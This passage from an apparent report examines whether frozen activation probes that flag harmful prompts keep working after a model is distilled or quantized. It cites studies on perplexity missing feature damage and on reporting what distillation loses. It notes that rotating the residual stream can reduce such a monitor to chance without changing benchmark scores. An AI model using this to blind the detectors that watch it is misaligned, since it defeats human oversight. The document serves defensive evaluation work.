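Developers who release a student usually publish benchmark scores, but these are a poor substitute for testing the detector because benchmarks measure what a model writes. Rotating the residual stream can reduce a frozen probe to chance without changing any benchmark score. Conversely, the DeepSeek students write very differently from their starting checkpoints, but the frozen probes rank prompts about as well on the students as on those checkpoints.

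Perplexity has the same limitation. It is the exponential of a model's average next-token loss, so a model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as one choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) compared perplexity with changes inside Gemma 2 2B while rounding its weights to fewer and fewer bits. Duan ran the same sparse autoencoder on the original and rounded models, and counted a feature as having survived if its activations in the two models had a correlation above 0.9.

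| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Features that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 28% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12% |

Judged by perplexity, where lower is better, the 7-bit model looked better than the original, although nearly a fifth of its features had changed noticeably. The 8-bit model looked slightly worse, although almost all its features had survived. In a second test that gave the model more context, perplexity also improved at 6 bits, where only half the features survived.

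Most of the features that didn't survive had become less accurate but hadn't disappeared, and at 6 bits none had a correlation below 0.5. Probes may be less sensitive than single features, since Duan's other study found that quantization rarely lowered a probe's AUC by much. The result is therefore most worrying for a detector built on one feature, especially a weak one. At 6 bits, only 5% of the quarter of Gemma features with the lowest peak activation survived, compared with 92% of the quarter with the highest. Duan didn't test distillation, but a measure that misses changes from simple rounding is unlikely to reliably detect changes from retraining on 800,000 samples.

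### Reporting what distillation loses

Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that this problem extends well beyond detectors. Wang calls the usual reasoning the retention assumption: if a student matches its teacher on the main score, it must have kept the abilities that made the teacher reliable. The assumption fails because training and evaluation look at only some of what a model does. For any other capability c, Wang defines the loss as an average difference between teacher T and student S:

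Δ_c = average over x in D_c of d_c( φ_c(T, x), φ_c(S, x) )

Here D_c is a set of inputs on which the capability matters, φ_c is a measurable property of that capability, and d_c compares the two models' measurements. For refusals, D_c could be requests close to the line between harmful and harmless, φ_c could be whether the model refuses, and d_c could be 1 when the two models disagree and 0 when they agree. One study that Wang cites tested distilled code models and found that they differed from the teacher in up to 62% of cases. Accuracy scores had missed these differences.

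Wang lists nine kinds of loss from distillation, including calibration, privacy and safety boundaries, and proposes that developers publish a short Distillation Loss Statement with each student model. The statement would give the intended use, the main score, the other capabilities that matter, how the developer tested them, and which losses the developer accepts and why.

One of the nine kinds covers internal representations, but none covers the detectors that read them. A student's representations can rotate far from those of its starting checkpoint without harming a probe, as they did in the DeepSeek students. For a detector, recall at a stated false-alarm rate is the useful quantity to report. The right baseline may also be the starting checkpoint instead of the teacher, as it is for our team's old probe.

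The main objection is that developers lack the resources to measure every capability of every release, but Wang doesn't ask for that. A narrow, low-risk use may need only a brief statement, and where no good measure exists, Wang would have the developer say so. Wang sets no numerical limits because a loss that is acceptable in one setting may be unacceptable in another. That is reasonable for a rule covering all distillation, but it would let a developer disclose a serious loss and call it acceptable. A team that relies on a detector can avoid this by setting its own limits before it sees the results, such as at least 85% recall with at most 1% false alarms.

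Checking a prompt detector takes a modest amount of work. Our team would need 1,500 harmless prompts to set the threshold, another 1,500 to measure false alarms, about 140 harmful prompts to measure recall, and a few hundred to train the new probe. Running fewer than 4,000 prompts through an eight-billion-parameter model takes little computation, and a second source of data would roughly double that. Labelling takes more effort, but the team can reuse the labels for the next release because whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on which model receives it. The team can reuse less for detectors that judge a model's answers, because each new student writes different answers, which need new labels.

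The checks add up for a company with hundreds of combinations of probe and model. It could use predictions like Duan's to decide which to test first, though Duan warns against substituting a prediction for the test. Skipping the checks is easiest to justify when the detector is only one of several safeguards and a missed request would do little harm. It is harder to justify for a filter for weapons requests, where a missed request could do serious harm.

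Whoever deploys the student also has to do part of the work. DeepSeek couldn't have tested our team's probe, because it didn't know the probe existed. But a developer can publish the student's exact starting checkpoint, as DeepSeek did, so that teams with a probe for that checkpoint know where to start testing.
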